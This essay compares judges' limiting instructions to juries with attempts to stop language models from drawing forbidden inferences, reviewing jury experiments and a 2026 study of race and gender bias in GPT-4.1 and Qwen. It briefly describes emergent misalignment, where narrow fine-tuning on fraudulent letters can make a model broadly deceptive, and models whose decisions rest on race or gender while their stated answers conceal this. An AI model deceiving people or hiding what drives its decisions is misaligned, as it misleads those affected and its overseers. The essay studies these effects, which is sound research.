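# Whether instructions or training constraints can stop a learned model from making a forbidden generalisation

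## What does it mean to forbid an inference or a generalisation?

Forbidding an inference means letting someone keep a piece of information but not draw a particular conclusion from it. Courts have long imposed such prohibitions on jurors. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now impose them on their models, sometimes through instructions and sometimes by constraining how a model learns.

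In an example from a legal text on vLex, a person steals a gun and later commits a murder with it. At the murder trial, the prosecutor may be able to tell the jury about the theft because it helps to show who the murderer was, since the thief had the weapon. But jurors may not reason that the defendant is the sort of person who steals, that such people commit crimes, and that he therefore probably committed this one. This reasoning is called a propensity inference, which goes from someone's past acts to their character, and from their character to how they acted on another occasion.

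In American federal trials, two Federal Rules of Evidence limit what a piece of evidence may be used to prove. Under Rule 404(b), a party may not use evidence of another crime, wrong or act to prove a person's character in order to show that the person acted in line with it, but the court may admit the same evidence for another purpose, such as proving motive, intent or identity. Under Rule 105, a judge who admits evidence for one purpose but not another must, if a party asks in time, restrict it to the permitted purpose and tell the jury so.

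The judge then gives a limiting instruction, which tells jurors to use the information for one purpose and not to draw a named inference from it. The Ninth Circuit's *2.10 Other Crimes, Wrongs, or Acts of Defendant*, a template for federal trial judges in the western United States, has a slot for the permitted purpose, such as identity. Jurors may not treat the other acts as proof of bad character or of "any propensity to commit crimes".

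Sklansky, in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013), sets this device beside a blunter one, the instruction to disregard. Judges use it when a witness has already blurted out something inadmissible, and it tells jurors to give that testimony no weight at all. The limiting instruction asks for something finer, since the juror has to keep the fact in mind, reason with it, and stop short of one particular conclusion. (Most lawyers doubt that jurors can do either; Sklansky thinks they do better than their reputation.)

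Writing for the Supreme Court in *Old Chief v. United States*, Souter (1997) quoted an earlier decision explaining that courts exclude evidence of bad character because it weighs too much with a jury, even though it may be logically persuasive. He also named a worse danger, that jurors unsure of guilt will convict anyway because a bad person deserves punishment. He described the forbidden step in the propensity inference as "generalizing a defendant's earlier bad act into bad character". A prohibited inference is a conclusion that a person or model has been told not to draw from information it has. The conclusion may well be probable, so the prohibition has to work even when the evidence supports it.

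A ban on an inference also needs a permitted inference that does not depend on the forbidden one, and courts sometimes fail to check for this. Klein (2020), in *Obviate!*, recounts the trial of Nicolas Gomez, whom prosecutors believed to be "Guero", a voice on wiretaps of a cocaine ring. To prove identity, they offered a small amount of cocaine found in a pair of trousers in his bedroom. Gomez argued that the cocaine could identify him as the voice only through an inference about his character, and in 2014 the full appeals court held that the trial judge had been wrong to admit it. An instruction to use the cocaine for identity but not for propensity would have told jurors both to make that inference and not to make it. By contrast, under the test in the New Jersey Courts' *Proof of Other Crimes, Wrongs, or Acts* (2016), an earlier crime may prove identity if its method is so unusual that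 it amounts to a signature. Jurors can then infer that the same man committed both crimes without relying on a judgement about his character.

### How a language model answers, and how it learns

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The numbers that determine the calculation are the model's weights, and a large model has many billions of them. The input text is the prompt. The system prompt is the part that a developer places before the user's messages, usually to give standing instructions.

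Training sets the weights. At each point in a training text, the model gives some probability *p* to the token that in fact came next, and the loss measures how badly it did:

loss = −log *p*

A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1; one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. Calculus then supplies the gradient, the direction and size of the change in the weights that would most quickly alter this loss. The training software takes a small step in the direction that lowers it:

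new weights = old weights − *η* × gradient

Here *η*, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Repeating this step over an enormous body of text produces a general-purpose model. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a smaller set of examples, changing the same weights. Some forms of fine-tuning use a score for the model's own answers instead of a fixed target text, but they still use gradients to update the weights.

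The training loss does not depend on which lesson the developer intended. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on a thousand fraudulent letters so that it can produce samples for staff training. A model that writes such letters only when someone asks for samples would have a low loss on this data, but a model that deceives its readers on every subject could have an equally low loss. Here, deceit on every subject is a forbidden generalisation, meaning a behaviour that the training examples tend to teach beyond their own domain and that the developer does not want. Researchers have seen training on narrow sets of bad examples produce broadly harmful models, an effect they call emergent misalignment.

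The parallel with the jury is close but not exact. The juror generalises about somebody else and may reach a wrong verdict on that person, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself.

A developer can try to forbid a generalisation with an instruction in the prompt, which acts when someone uses the model, or with a constraint on training, which acts while the weights are changing. The model processes the instruction together with the rest of the text, and its weights stay the same, so removing the instruction leaves the model exactly as it was before. A training constraint might add a penalty to the loss, so that a step towards general deceit increases the total loss, or it might block certain changes outright. Any effect it has stays in the weights after training ends, even though the constraint no longer applies. The two methods differ in timing rather than form, since an English sentence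 can also influence training if the developer writes it into the training examples.

### Three things a prohibition might achieve

A model might be asked to assess the case file of a defendant who once stole a gun, under a system prompt that forbids inferring a defendant's character from his past. "The prohibition worked" could mean that the model does not state the forbidden conclusion, that the conclusion does not affect its decision, or that the model has no tendency to infer present guilt from an old theft.

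A model can pass the test of what it voices and fail the other two. Suppose it writes three careful paragraphs about the gun, the witnesses and the alibi, doesn't mention character, and puts the probability of guilt at 70 per cent. The developer then runs the file again, replacing the description of a theft with a statement only that the defendant had the gun before the killing. The probability falls to 50 per cent. Both versions put the gun in the defendant's hands, so the twenty-point difference seems to come from counting the theft against the defendant's character, though the written answer gave no sign of this. When the developer restores the theft and deletes the system prompt, the model writes that someone with this record probably did it.

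The numbers in that example are invented, but real models can also differ in what they say and how they decide. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) had models make decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion, and measured only the odds of "yes" against "no" as the next token. In a scholarship case, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 leaned further towards "yes" for male applicants than for female ones in each of the four racial groups tested, by an average margin that roughly doubles the odds. The model had no instruction to ignore gender in that run, so the result doesn't show whether such instructions work. It does show that a decision can depend on gender even when the one-word answer expresses no prejudice.

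A court that forbids an inference requires only that the verdict not rest on it. A juror may still believe afterwards that thieves are dangerous. Developers often need the model not to have the forbidden disposition at all, because the same weights are used in many conversations and some of them will lack the instruction. A prompt alone cannot remove the disposition, because it does not change the weights. Training could, but it is hard to prove that it has, because the claim covers every possible prompt and testers can try only some of them.

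### The blinded baseline

For decisions, a more exact standard is the blinded baseline, which is the decision the same person or model would have made if it had never received the forbidden information. A prohibition succeeds in a given case if the decision made under it, with the information, matches this baseline.

The Massachusetts Court System's *Excluded Question; Stricken Evidence* (2009), a model jury instruction, compares disregarding testimony to adding up a column of numbers and then going back to subtract one of them. The comparison holds if each piece of evidence adds a fixed amount. But if the stricken testimony also led a juror to distrust an alibi witness, it changed another number in the column, and subtracting the original number leaves that change in place. The safe method is to add up the column again without the testimony.

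A juror who has heard a piece of evidence cannot decide the case again without having heard it. Experimenters can only compare people who heard the evidence with people who did not, which gives an average effect but doesn't show whether any one juror's decision was biased. With a model, an experimenter can easily rerun the decision by opening a new conversation, leaving the information out, and using the same weights.

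Christian and Mazor built their study this way. They adapted 65 scenarios from a dataset that Tamkin and colleagues had used before them, each ending in a yes-or-no decision where "yes" favoured the person, and produced every combination of two genders and four racial groups, for 520 prompts. A further 65 versions left out race and gender and used "they". Their measure of the model's response was

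*r* = log [ *p*(yes) / *p*(no) ]

and the distance from the baseline in a single case is the absolute difference between *r* with the information and *r* without it. With no instruction to ignore anything, that distance averaged 1.34 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Chinese model, and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. A shift of 1.34 multiplies or divides the odds by about 3.8, and a shift of 3.85 does so by about 47. Both are older models, and some of the distance may come from the rewording that blinding requires rather than from race or gender as such. Rewording cannot be the whole story, though. When Christian and Mazor predicted each response from its blinded counterpart, adding race and gender to the prediction improved it significantly for both models.

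A more familiar test of fairness, whether a system treats groups equally on average, is a weaker standard. Suppose a blinded model would approve each of two loan applications with even odds, so that *r* = 0. Once the model sees the applicant's race, *r* becomes +2 for Black applicants and −2 for white applicants on the first application, and the reverse on the second. Each group's average *r* is still zero, but race has changed the chance of approval in all four cases, from 50 per cent to either 88 or 12 per cent.

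Equal averages can also hide a shift that everyone shares. If seeing race and gender made a model equally more generous to all applicants, comparing groups would not reveal that the information had changed the decisions. Qwen did become more positive overall when the prompt included race and gender, in addition to showing differences between groups. Christian and Mazor also found opposite biases offsetting each other in the average across a separate set of 60 disputes between a user and someone else. GPT-4.1 favoured the user's side on average, but leaned against the user in a minority of disputes. As they argue, a bias towards one user does not correct a bias against another.

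Comparing a decision with the baseline shows only whether the forbidden information had any influence, not whether the decision is good. A blinded model may still judge badly on the facts that remain, and Christian and Mazor accept that fairness sometimes depends on knowing a fact rather than ignoring it.

Limiting instructions complicate this comparison. If a juror may use the theft to establish identity, then a version of the trial with no theft in it removes the permitted inference along with the forbidden one. The right comparison is a trial in which the jury gets the permitted content in some other form. In *Old Chief*, the defendant was charged with possessing a gun after a felony conviction, so the prosecution had to prove the earlier conviction, and the court record showed that it was for an assault causing serious injury. He offered to admit to a qualifying felony without naming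 it. Souter held that the trial judge should not have admitted the full record after that offer, because the admission proved the same legal point without encouraging jurors to reason from his character. Where such a substitute exists, the baseline is a trial that uses it. In the Gomez case, no substitute could have existed if the cocaine implicated him only through an inference about his character.

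To check for a forbidden generalisation, developers can compare the fine-tuned model with the model before fine-tuning. The bank's model should respond differently from the earlier one when someone asks for an example of fraud, but it should be no more deceptive than before on questions about medicine or cooking. Developers usually keep the old weights, so they can ask both models the same questions. This comparison is less exact than deleting a line from a prompt, because fine-tuning may also change tone, length or skill in ways that nobody minds. The developer therefore has to decide beforehand which differences count.

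## Do people follow limiting instructions, and why do they fail?

American courts presume that jurors follow a judge's instructions about evidence, but some prominent judges have said that jurors can't. Federal appeals judge Learned Hand wrote in 1932 that limiting instructions call for "a mental gymnastic which is beyond, not only their powers, but anybody's else". In 1949 Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson called the belief that instructions can overcome prejudice "unmitigated fiction", and said that all practising lawyers knew it. The courts have kept the presumption mainly because it is useful. In *Richardson v. Marsh* (1987), which Sklansky quotes, the Supreme Court called it a pragmatic rule and a reasonable compromise between the interests of the state and the defendant, without claiming to be certain it was true.

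The Court has made exceptions for confessions. *Bruton v. United States* (1968) dealt with joint trials in which one defendant's confession also implicates the other. Courts had been admitting such confessions with an instruction to use them only against the person who made them. The Court held that the instruction did not adequately protect the other defendant, quoting a California decision that a jury cannot "segregate evidence into separate intellectual boxes". Justice White dissented, arguing that people often disregard a relevant "fact" once they have good grounds for doubting it, and later experiments partly support him.

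Outside these exceptions, courts usually find an instruction sufficient, but they sometimes assume the opposite. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes the case of John Antonio Poole, who received a mandatory life sentence in Michigan at eighteen. His jury had heard an inadmissible statement in which his uncle implicated him, and his lawyer had not objected. An appeals court excused the lawyer, reasoning that an instruction to disregard the statement would probably have drawn the jury's attention to it.

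### Two ways to measure compliance

*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) recounts a 1997 experiment by Kassin and Sommers in which college students read about a man on trial for murdering his estranged wife and a neighbour. The evidence was weak, and 24 per cent of the students who read only that evidence found him guilty. Other students also read about a wiretapped telephone call in which he incriminated himself. The share of these students who found him guilty was 79 per cent when the judge admitted the call, 55 per cent when the judge told them to disregard it because the police had recorded it without a warrant, and 24 per cent when the judge told them to disregard it because nobody could make out the words on the tape.

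The students who never read about the call supply the blinded baseline. The experiment also shows what the call did when nobody forbade its use, so it is possible to calculate how much of its effect each instruction removed:

share removed = (rate with evidence − rate with evidence and instruction) / (rate with evidence − rate without evidence)

The warrant instruction removed (79 − 55) / (79 − 24), or 44 per cent, of the tape's effect on convictions, and the instruction about the inaudible tape removed 100 per cent. Whether the warrant instruction worked depends on the comparison. It cut convictions by 24 points but left them 31 points above the baseline. Many experiments in this field allow only one of these comparisons, and much of the disagreement about limiting instructions comes from this.

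An instruction to disregard information can also increase its effect. In a University of Chicago experiment that Broeder published in 1959, mock juries listened to a recorded trial about a car accident and set the damages. Juries that learned the driver had no insurance awarded $33,000 on average, and juries that learned he was insured awarded $37,000. A third set learned he was insured, then heard an objection and an instruction to disregard that fact, and awarded $46,000. The instruction had more than tripled the effect of the information. The experiment used only thirty juries, so a few unusual awards could have moved these averages a lot. Some later experiments have found a similar increase and others have not.

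### Experiments with earlier convictions

Experiments on a defendant's criminal record are the nearest match to a ban on the propensity inference. American courts often let jurors hear about an earlier conviction to help them judge whether the defendant is a truthful witness, but forbid them to treat it as a sign of guilt. Wissler and Saks tested this instruction on mock jurors in 1985. The jurors seem to have done the reverse of what they were told. The record affected their judgements of guilt but not how believable they found the defendant.

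Greene and Dodge ran a similar test in 1995 with a summary of a bank robbery. Some participants learned that the defendant had an earlier conviction, and some of those also read an instruction to use it only to help identify the robber. The instruction did not significantly change the share who voted to convict. Greene and Dodge concluded that limiting instructions do not control the effect of a criminal record. Sklansky objects that a juror could have followed this instruction exactly and still reasoned that a convicted criminal was more likely to be the robber. The cocaine in the Gomez trial raised the same problem.

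Cicchini and White (2018), in *Convictions Based on Character*, used a much clearer instruction. They recruited 249 American adults online, who read about a man accused of touching a woman's buttocks at a party while she slept. Half read a statement, agreed by the prosecution and the defence, that if anyone had touched her, it was the defendant. The other half instead learned that he had a conviction for touching another woman without her consent three years earlier. The researchers instructed this second group to consider the conviction only on the question of identity, and the instruction included two warnings against reasoning from his character.

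The agreed statement settled identity, while the old conviction was weak evidence of it. Jurors who obeyed the instruction should therefore have convicted no more often than jurors who had the statement. But Cicchini and White found that 48.0 per cent of the people who read about the conviction voted guilty (60 of 125), compared with 33.1 per cent of those who had the statement (41 of 124). A difference that large would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. The group that knew about the conviction was also more confident, averaging 7.0 on a ten-point scale, compared with 6.4 for the other group.

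This is good evidence that jurors drew the forbidden inference despite the instruction. The comparison also suits a limiting instruction, because the agreed statement is a substitute like the admission in *Old Chief*. It may slightly overstate the effect, since jurors could also see a defendant who concedes so much as honest. But nobody in the experiment read about the conviction without the instruction, so the results don't show how much the instruction helped. If such a group would have convicted at 65 per cent, the instruction removed about half of the conviction's effect; if at 48 per cent, it removed none. Cicchini and White say their findings show that such instructions are "not effective", but the findings show this only if an effective instruction must remove the whole effect.

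### Sklansky's defence of the instructions

Sklansky takes a more favourable view, based on 33 published experiments. He thinks the instructions probably work, though imperfectly, and better under some conditions than others.

Results vary, and even experiments with the same design have tended to disagree. Mock jurors in one experiment disregarded an illegal wiretap only if the charge was serious. In another, they ignored inadmissible evidence for the prosecution but not for the defence. Demaine found in 2008 that an elaborate instruction worked and a minimal one failed. Sklansky found that later writers had misreported some of the successes. For example, Cornish and Sealy found at the London School of Economics in 1973 that mock jurors were more likely to convict a defendant with an earlier conviction only if it was for a similar offence, and that an instruction to disregard it removed the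 effect entirely. The instruction worked in both of the cases they used, a rape and a theft, but other scholars have since described it as working in only one of them, working slightly, or not working at all.

Sklansky also argues that the experiments' designs are biased against finding that instructions work. Some experiments, including Wissler and Saks's, compare instructed jurors only with jurors who never heard the evidence. Sklansky likens this to testing a drug by comparing patients who take it with people who were never ill. Such a test can show that the drug is not a perfect cure, but not that it does nothing. Most of the experiments leave out deliberation. In several, researchers treat the lack of a statistically significant difference as proof that the instruction had no effect, when the sample may have been too small to detect one. In some, researchers ask participants whether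 they believe the defendant is guilty, but a juror may believe this and still vote to acquit, as the judge's instruction requires.

Publication may add to the bias because journals prefer positive results. Most of these researchers set out to show that inadmissible evidence affects verdicts, so for them a positive result is one in which the instruction fails. Sklansky's argument here is plausible, but he does not estimate the size of the distortion.

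The best quantitative summary is a 2006 meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues, which statistically pooled the results of many experiments. They found that inadmissible evidence still had a small but consistent effect on verdicts after jurors were instructed to disregard it, though they had expected the instructions to be useless or harmful. The effect was smaller when the judge gave a reason that made sense to jurors, and when the judge repeated at the end of the trial that they must ignore anything ruled inadmissible. Sklansky cites the meta-analysis as evidence that instructions mostly work, while Sandberg and colleagues cite it as evidence that jurors do not disregard what they should.

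A small remaining effect is consistent with both readings, and the two sides mostly apply different standards to it. Sklansky asks whether the remaining error adds much to the errors that trials contain anyway. For some rules, a partly effective instruction is enough, because the rules are meant to influence conduct outside the courtroom. For example, a rule that stops plaintiffs from using a company's later repairs as proof of fault can still encourage repairs even if it only makes them much less damaging in court. The sceptics ask whether the verdict matches the blinded baseline. Some courts have claimed to meet that standard, though it may seem too strict for any human institution. Cicchini and White quote a Wisconsin decision that after a proper instruction the prejudice is "presumed erased from the jury's mind". The evidence is clearly against that claim.

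On limiting instructions in particular, the disagreement is substantive, and Sklansky's own table gives his view little support. Seven of the 33 experiments it lists tested an instruction to use an earlier conviction for one purpose but not another, and by his summaries all seven instructions failed or backfired. His clearest successes, such as Cornish and Sealy's, come from instructions to disregard evidence altogether. Four other experiments tested an instruction to consider several charges separately, and two reported some success.

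His criticisms do weaken several of the seven studies. Three had no comparison group that heard about the conviction but received no instruction, and a fourth, by Greene and Dodge, had faulty wording. However, in a 1990 experiment by Schaefer and Hansen, which is missing from his table but cited by Wistrich and colleagues, a limiting instruction greatly reduced votes to convict. Still, there is very little evidence that jurors can know about a conviction, use it for one purpose and keep it out of their judgement of guilt.

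### Judges

Judges know why the rules of evidence exist and have practice applying them, so they might be better than jurors at setting information aside. Wistrich and colleagues tested 265 judges at five judicial conferences. The judges read short cases and decided them as they would in court. In each case, some judges received only the admissible facts, while others also received information they had to ignore. In three of the cases below (the privileged conversation, the sexual history and the fraud convictions), the judges first ruled on whether the information was admissible. For these cases, the last column gives the decisions of the judges who excluded it. For the cooperation case, the column gives the sentences from judges who refused the prosecutor's request to use the information.

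| Information to ignore | Judges who did not see it | Judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Injured man's settlement demand of $175,000 | Average award $1,396,000 | Average award $612,000 |
| Injured man's settlement demand of $10 million | Average award $808,000 | Average award $2,210,000 |
| Private talk with a lawyer in which the plaintiff admits the weakness of his claim | 55.6% found for him | 29.2% found for him |
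| Sexual history of a woman alleging assault | 49.1% convicted | 20.0% convicted |
| Injured man's old fraud convictions | Average award $778,000 | Average award $685,000 |
| Facts a drug offender revealed under a promise not to use them against him | 78 months in prison | 85.9 months in prison |
| Drugs and a gun found in a car search | 23.9% found good grounds to search | 27.7% found good grounds to search |

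The differences in the first four rows and in the sentencing case are statistically significant, and the difference in fraud convictions falls just short of significance. The gaps remain when the judges who admitted the evidence are counted too. In that case, 28 per cent of the judges who read the private conversation found for the plaintiff, and 17 per cent of those who read the sexual history convicted. Like Cicchini and White's experiment, this one measures how far the judges' decisions were from the blinded baseline, and it can't show how much worse they would have done without the rule.

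The car search is an exception. The judges had to decide whether a police officer had good enough grounds to search a car boot, and those who knew what he found there answered much like those who did not. The study had an 87 per cent chance of detecting a thirty-point gap between the two groups but only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point gap, so the judges may have been somewhat biased, though probably not as badly as in the case about sexual history. They also managed to ignore a confession that police had obtained after the suspect asked for a lawyer. Wistrich and colleagues note that both successes involved constitutional rights. The question in the search case was also narrower than most, because the judges had to assess a fixed list of things the officer had seen and smelled, and that may have made it easier to ignore what he found afterwards.

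### Why a known fact is hard to set aside

Some jurors may not want to comply. A juror convinced by a damning recording may see no good reason to acquit a guilty man because the police lacked a warrant. Ordering jurors to ignore the recording can make them even less willing to do so. Psychologists use the term reactance for the tendency to resist when someone restricts our freedom to choose. Snyder and Wicklund (1976) found that people who had supported a position largely turned against it when they heard that they had no choice but to agree. Wolf and Montgomery's 1977 mock-jury experiment fits this pattern, since participants ignored police testimony that the judge had ruled inadmissible unless the judge also admonished them to ignore it. Sklansky doubts that this result applies widely, because the legal objection in the experiment made so little sense that jurors had no reason to respect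 it.

Other jurors may want to follow the instruction but be unable to. The psychologist Wegner proposed that trying to suppress a thought sets off an "ironic process". To check that you aren't thinking of something, you have to keep it available for comparison, which makes it more likely to come to mind, especially if you are tired or busy with something else. In his best-known experiment, he told students not to think of a white bear, but they thought of one more than once a minute. When he later let them think freely, they thought of it more often than before.

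Jurors at a long trial have a lot else to think about, so the theory predicts that they will struggle to suppress thoughts. But as Sklansky argues, courts ask jurors not to use certain evidence, which doesn't require forgetting it. Wegner's experiment measured how often people had a thought, and a juror could think about the defendant's earlier conviction every minute while still voting on the rest of the evidence. Ironic processes could explain a wrong verdict only if thinking about a fact more often also gave it more weight.

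Belief perseverance is a more serious obstacle, because it can bias jurors who have put the original fact out of their minds. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard demonstrated it in a 1975 study in which students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told some students that they had done very well and others that they had done badly, then revealed that every note was fake and the scores meant nothing. Students given high scores still expected to do well at a real version of the task, and those given low scores expected to do badly. The students had already found explanations for their scores. One woman had decided that she was good at judging suicide notes because she liked the poetry of Sylvia Plath, who killed herself. Her explanation did not depend on the score being right, so she could keep it after she knew the score was false.

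Golding and Hauselt (1994) measured how much of such an impression people can undo. As Wistrich and colleagues describe the study, a stooge told participants something unpleasant about a teaching assistant, whom they then rated for niceness on a ten-point scale. The average rating was 9.33 among people who heard nothing bad and 6.58 among those who heard the gossip. It was 6.71 when the stooge added that she probably shouldn't have said it, and 8.09 when she explained that she had been thinking of somebody else. By the measure used above for Kassin and Sommers, the first remark removed about 5 per cent of the damage and the second about 55 per cent, so people still held part of the story against the assistant even when they knew it was about someone else.

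Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once we know it happened. It affects cases where a judge or juror must decide what someone could have foreseen, such as whether a driver was careless or a search was justified. Knowing the outcome makes the facts that pointed to it more noticeable and the others less so. The car search in the judges' experiment should have produced this bias, and Wistrich and colleagues were surprised that it did not.

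The story model, the most influential account of jurors' reasoning, suggests that these influences are part of how people understand a trial. Pennington and Hastie, who developed it in the 1980s and early 1990s, proposed that jurors fit the evidence into a story about what happened, then match the story to the verdicts the judge has defined. Jurors also interpret each new piece of evidence in light of the story so far. A juror who learns early on that the defendant has a conviction for assault may later hear a witness describe a raised hand and imagine a threat. To disregard the conviction, the juror would then have to reinterpret the witness's testimony as well.

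Sklansky accepts the story model but denies that it makes compliance impossible. Jurors already have to decide what their story should explain, and they leave out many things, such as the courtroom furniture and last night's dreams. They can exclude a piece of testimony in the same way and still weigh everything else as a whole. They also routinely undo earlier interpretations during a trial, as new witnesses contradict old ones. The model doesn't imply that all of this reasoning is unconscious, so a juror can notice that a story relies on a forbidden inference and give it less weight.

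This shows that a juror could comply, but not how often jurors do. Jurors can also revise a story more easily when a new witness contradicts it than when a judge excludes evidence that still seems true. The contradiction gives them a replacement for the old belief. After a ruling, the old belief still fits the facts as they understand them, and the students with the suicide notes kept their beliefs even after learning that the facts were false.

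### What helps

A good reason helps, if it is a reason to doubt the evidence. In Kassin and Sommers's experiment the inaudible tape had no effect on verdicts at all, while the illegal one kept more than half of its effect. The participants in Golding and Hauselt's study likewise made more allowance for a mistake than for an indiscretion. These results support Justice White's remark in *Bruton*, but only for information that people come to distrust. Steblay and colleagues found a similar pattern across many experiments: telling jurors that evidence was unreliable or irrelevant reduced its influence, whereas telling them that it was illegally obtained went with a larger remaining effect. (There are exceptions. Fleming and colleagues reported in 1999 that mock jurors did disregard illegally obtained evidence.)

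A judge giving a limiting instruction can't tell jurors that the defendant's earlier conviction never happened, because it did, and they may still need it for the permitted purpose. Pickel found in 1995 that mock jurors disregarded an inadmissible conviction when the judge gave no explanation, but not when the judge explained the law. The law excludes such convictions because people give them too much weight, and that reason may not persuade a juror who thinks the conviction deserves that weight.

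Making people suspicious of the motives for presenting information can lead them to disregard it, even when it is true. Fein and colleagues (1997) tested this in two experiments with mock jurors. In one, the jurors read a newspaper story in which the defence lawyer questioned why the press was printing incriminating information. In the other, the lawyer objected to inadmissible testimony and questioned the prosecutor's motives for introducing it. In both, the verdicts were close to those of people who had never seen the information. Sandberg and colleagues point out that only a lawyer could use this method in court. A judge who questioned one side's motives would give that side grounds for an appeal.

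Deliberation probably helps too, because other jurors may object when someone mentions forbidden evidence. Kerwin and Shaffer (1994) found that an instruction to disregard police testimony seemed to work completely for mock jurors who deliberated, and only partly for those who decided alone. Deliberation changed their verdicts, which is enough for a court, but not their private beliefs about the defendant. But in a 1970s experiment, Hans and Doob found that discussion made an earlier conviction more influential. Steblay and colleagues had only four tests of deliberation to draw on.

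Sandberg and colleagues combined several measures meant to help people disregard inadmissible evidence. Their participants read about a man who shot someone in a bar fight and claimed self-defence, and learned of an old conviction that the judge ruled inadmissible. In a first study of 322 people, everyone received the judge's instruction to disregard the conviction. The researchers added or left out each of four other measures, using every combination, which made sixteen groups. Some participants promised at the start to ignore inadmissible evidence, and some gave future jurors advice on how to ignore it. Some read the judge's explanation that a conviction this old is less relevant. Some read a closing speech in which the defence lawyer suggested that the prosecution had raised the conviction because its case was weak.

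None of the measures had a significant effect alone. The only significant result among fifteen tests was the interaction of all four (*p* = 0.03). The researchers reported that acquittals rose from 48 per cent with none of the measures to 60 per cent with all of them. The number of tests weakens this support, because fifteen independent tests would have about a 54 per cent chance of producing at least one result below 0.05 even if no measure had any effect.

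The interaction is also an odd basis for recommending the package. Researchers usually code each measure in such an experiment as +1 when present and −1 when absent, and the interaction is the product of the four numbers. That product is +1 both for people who received all four measures and for people who received none. The term therefore raises the predicted acquittal rate equally in both groups, and can't show that one did better than the other. If Sandberg and colleagues used this coding, their published coefficients imply an acquittal rate of about 55 per cent with none of the measures, and a gain of about five points from the package instead of twelve.

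Their second study, with 624 new participants, tested the whole package directly. The conviction rates were:

- 43.5 per cent (70 of 161) among people who never learned of the old conviction;
- 44.7 per cent (68 of 152) among people who learned of it with no objection;
- 46.5 per cent (72 of 155) among people whom the judge told to disregard it;
- 37.2 per cent (58 of 156) among people who had that instruction and all four extra measures.

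Overall, the four groups did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.37). The difference between the ordinary instruction and the package was significant only in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction (*p* = 0.049; two-tailed *p* = 0.098). Sandberg and colleagues write that people with the ordinary instruction were 1.47 times more likely to convict, but that figure is an odds ratio, and their conviction rate was 1.25 times as high.

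The main problem is that the old conviction raised the conviction rate by only about one point when nobody objected. There was almost no bias for an instruction to remove, so we can't tell from the ordinary instruction's failure whether such instructions work. The package brought convictions six points below the blinded baseline, whereas removing only the old conviction's influence would have left the rate near 43.5 per cent. If the drop is real, it suggests that the extra measures made people more inclined to acquit in general, perhaps because the closing speech called the prosecution's case weak.

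### From mock juries to real ones

Participants in these experiments spend very little time on a case, and their verdicts have no real consequences. In Sandberg and colleagues' second study, they spent a little over eight minutes on average. The study had no attention check, and one participant voted not guilty while commenting that they would have convicted the man of second-degree murder, which was the charge. Cicchini and White did include a check, and 88 per cent of their participants correctly identified the elements of the crime. Sklansky, who has good reason to distrust these experiments, does not object to the use of mock jurors. Studies comparing them with real jurors have found no large or consistent differences in how they reason. He is more worried that most mock jurors never deliberate, which real juries always do.

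Evidence from real jury rooms is scarce. Diamond and colleagues studied video recordings of jury deliberations in fifty Arizona civil trials, and expected to see jurors struggling with limiting instructions. They saw no sign of it, but few of the trials involved such instructions, and the instructions rarely concerned anything important. Some juries were told to disregard evidence about insurance or limit their use of it, and these instructions seemed to work only in part. Jurors also often speculated about insurance in trials where nobody had mentioned it, so excluding the evidence would not have stopped them from discussing the subject in those trials.

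## Can a prompt make a model ignore what it has just been shown?

In January 2026, Christian and Mazor tested whether an instruction could bring a model's decisions back to the blinded baseline, meaning the decisions it makes when it isn't shown a person's race and gender. Telling Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1 to ignore race and gender moved their decisions further from that baseline.

To the same 520 prompts, built from 65 scenarios, they added one of three instructions. One told the model not to discriminate by race or gender, one told it to ignore all such information, and one asked what it would have decided "if you didn't know" the person's race or gender. They also tried a longer method. In the same conversation, they supplied a rewritten scenario with race and gender removed, presented it as the model's own work, and told the model to think only about that version. The average distances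 from the blinded baseline, in log odds of "yes", were:

| Added to the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Don't discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| "Ignore" | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| "If you didn't know" | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Rewritten scenario in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A distance of 9.24 multiplies or divides the odds of "yes" by about 10,000. That overstates the practical damage, because a model that is already nearly certain can move far on this scale without changing its decision. A move from 99 to 99.99 per cent, for example, is a distance of 4.6. The table therefore doesn't show how many decisions changed. Some probably did change, since the "if you didn't know" question made "yes" much more likely, particularly in scenarios where the blinded answer was "no".

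The instructions helped a little by the more familiar test of fairness. They mostly reduced the differences between groups, but both models still favoured Black people under all three instructions, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly under two of them.

Group bias can shrink while decisions move away from the baseline. Suppose a blinded model would approve a loan with even odds, so that *r* = 0. When the prompt includes gender, *r* is 2 for women and 0 for men, so the gap between them is 2 and the average distance from the baseline is 1. If an instruction then raises *r* to 5 for everyone, the gap disappears, but the average distance rises to 5 and the model approves almost every applicant.

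With the rewritten scenarios, race and gender no longer had a significant effect on the answers, but GPT-4.1's answers were almost twice as far from the baseline as they had been with no instruction. On average, GPT-4.1 leaned too far towards "yes" and Qwen too far towards "no".

In some scenarios the instruction reversed the bias. In the scholarship case, GPT-4.1 initially favoured men, roughly doubling their odds. When Christian and Mazor asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender, it favoured women instead, multiplying their odds by about seven. Qwen slightly favoured women in the same case, but favoured men after they told it not to discriminate. A person who tries to correct for a bias without knowing its size could also overcorrect.

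One weakness of the design is that the baseline seems to use the plain question without the added instructions, so some of the extra distance may come from the new wording and not from race or gender. Adding each instruction to the blinded scenarios too would separate the two effects. A developer who wants the blinded decision has the same problem either way, because they can't give the instruction without adding its wording.

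### Asking a copy that has not seen the information

Christian and Mazor then gave each model a tool for prompting a copy of itself, with the same weights but no access to the conversation. If the model leaves race and gender out of the prompt, the copy's answer is the blinded decision.

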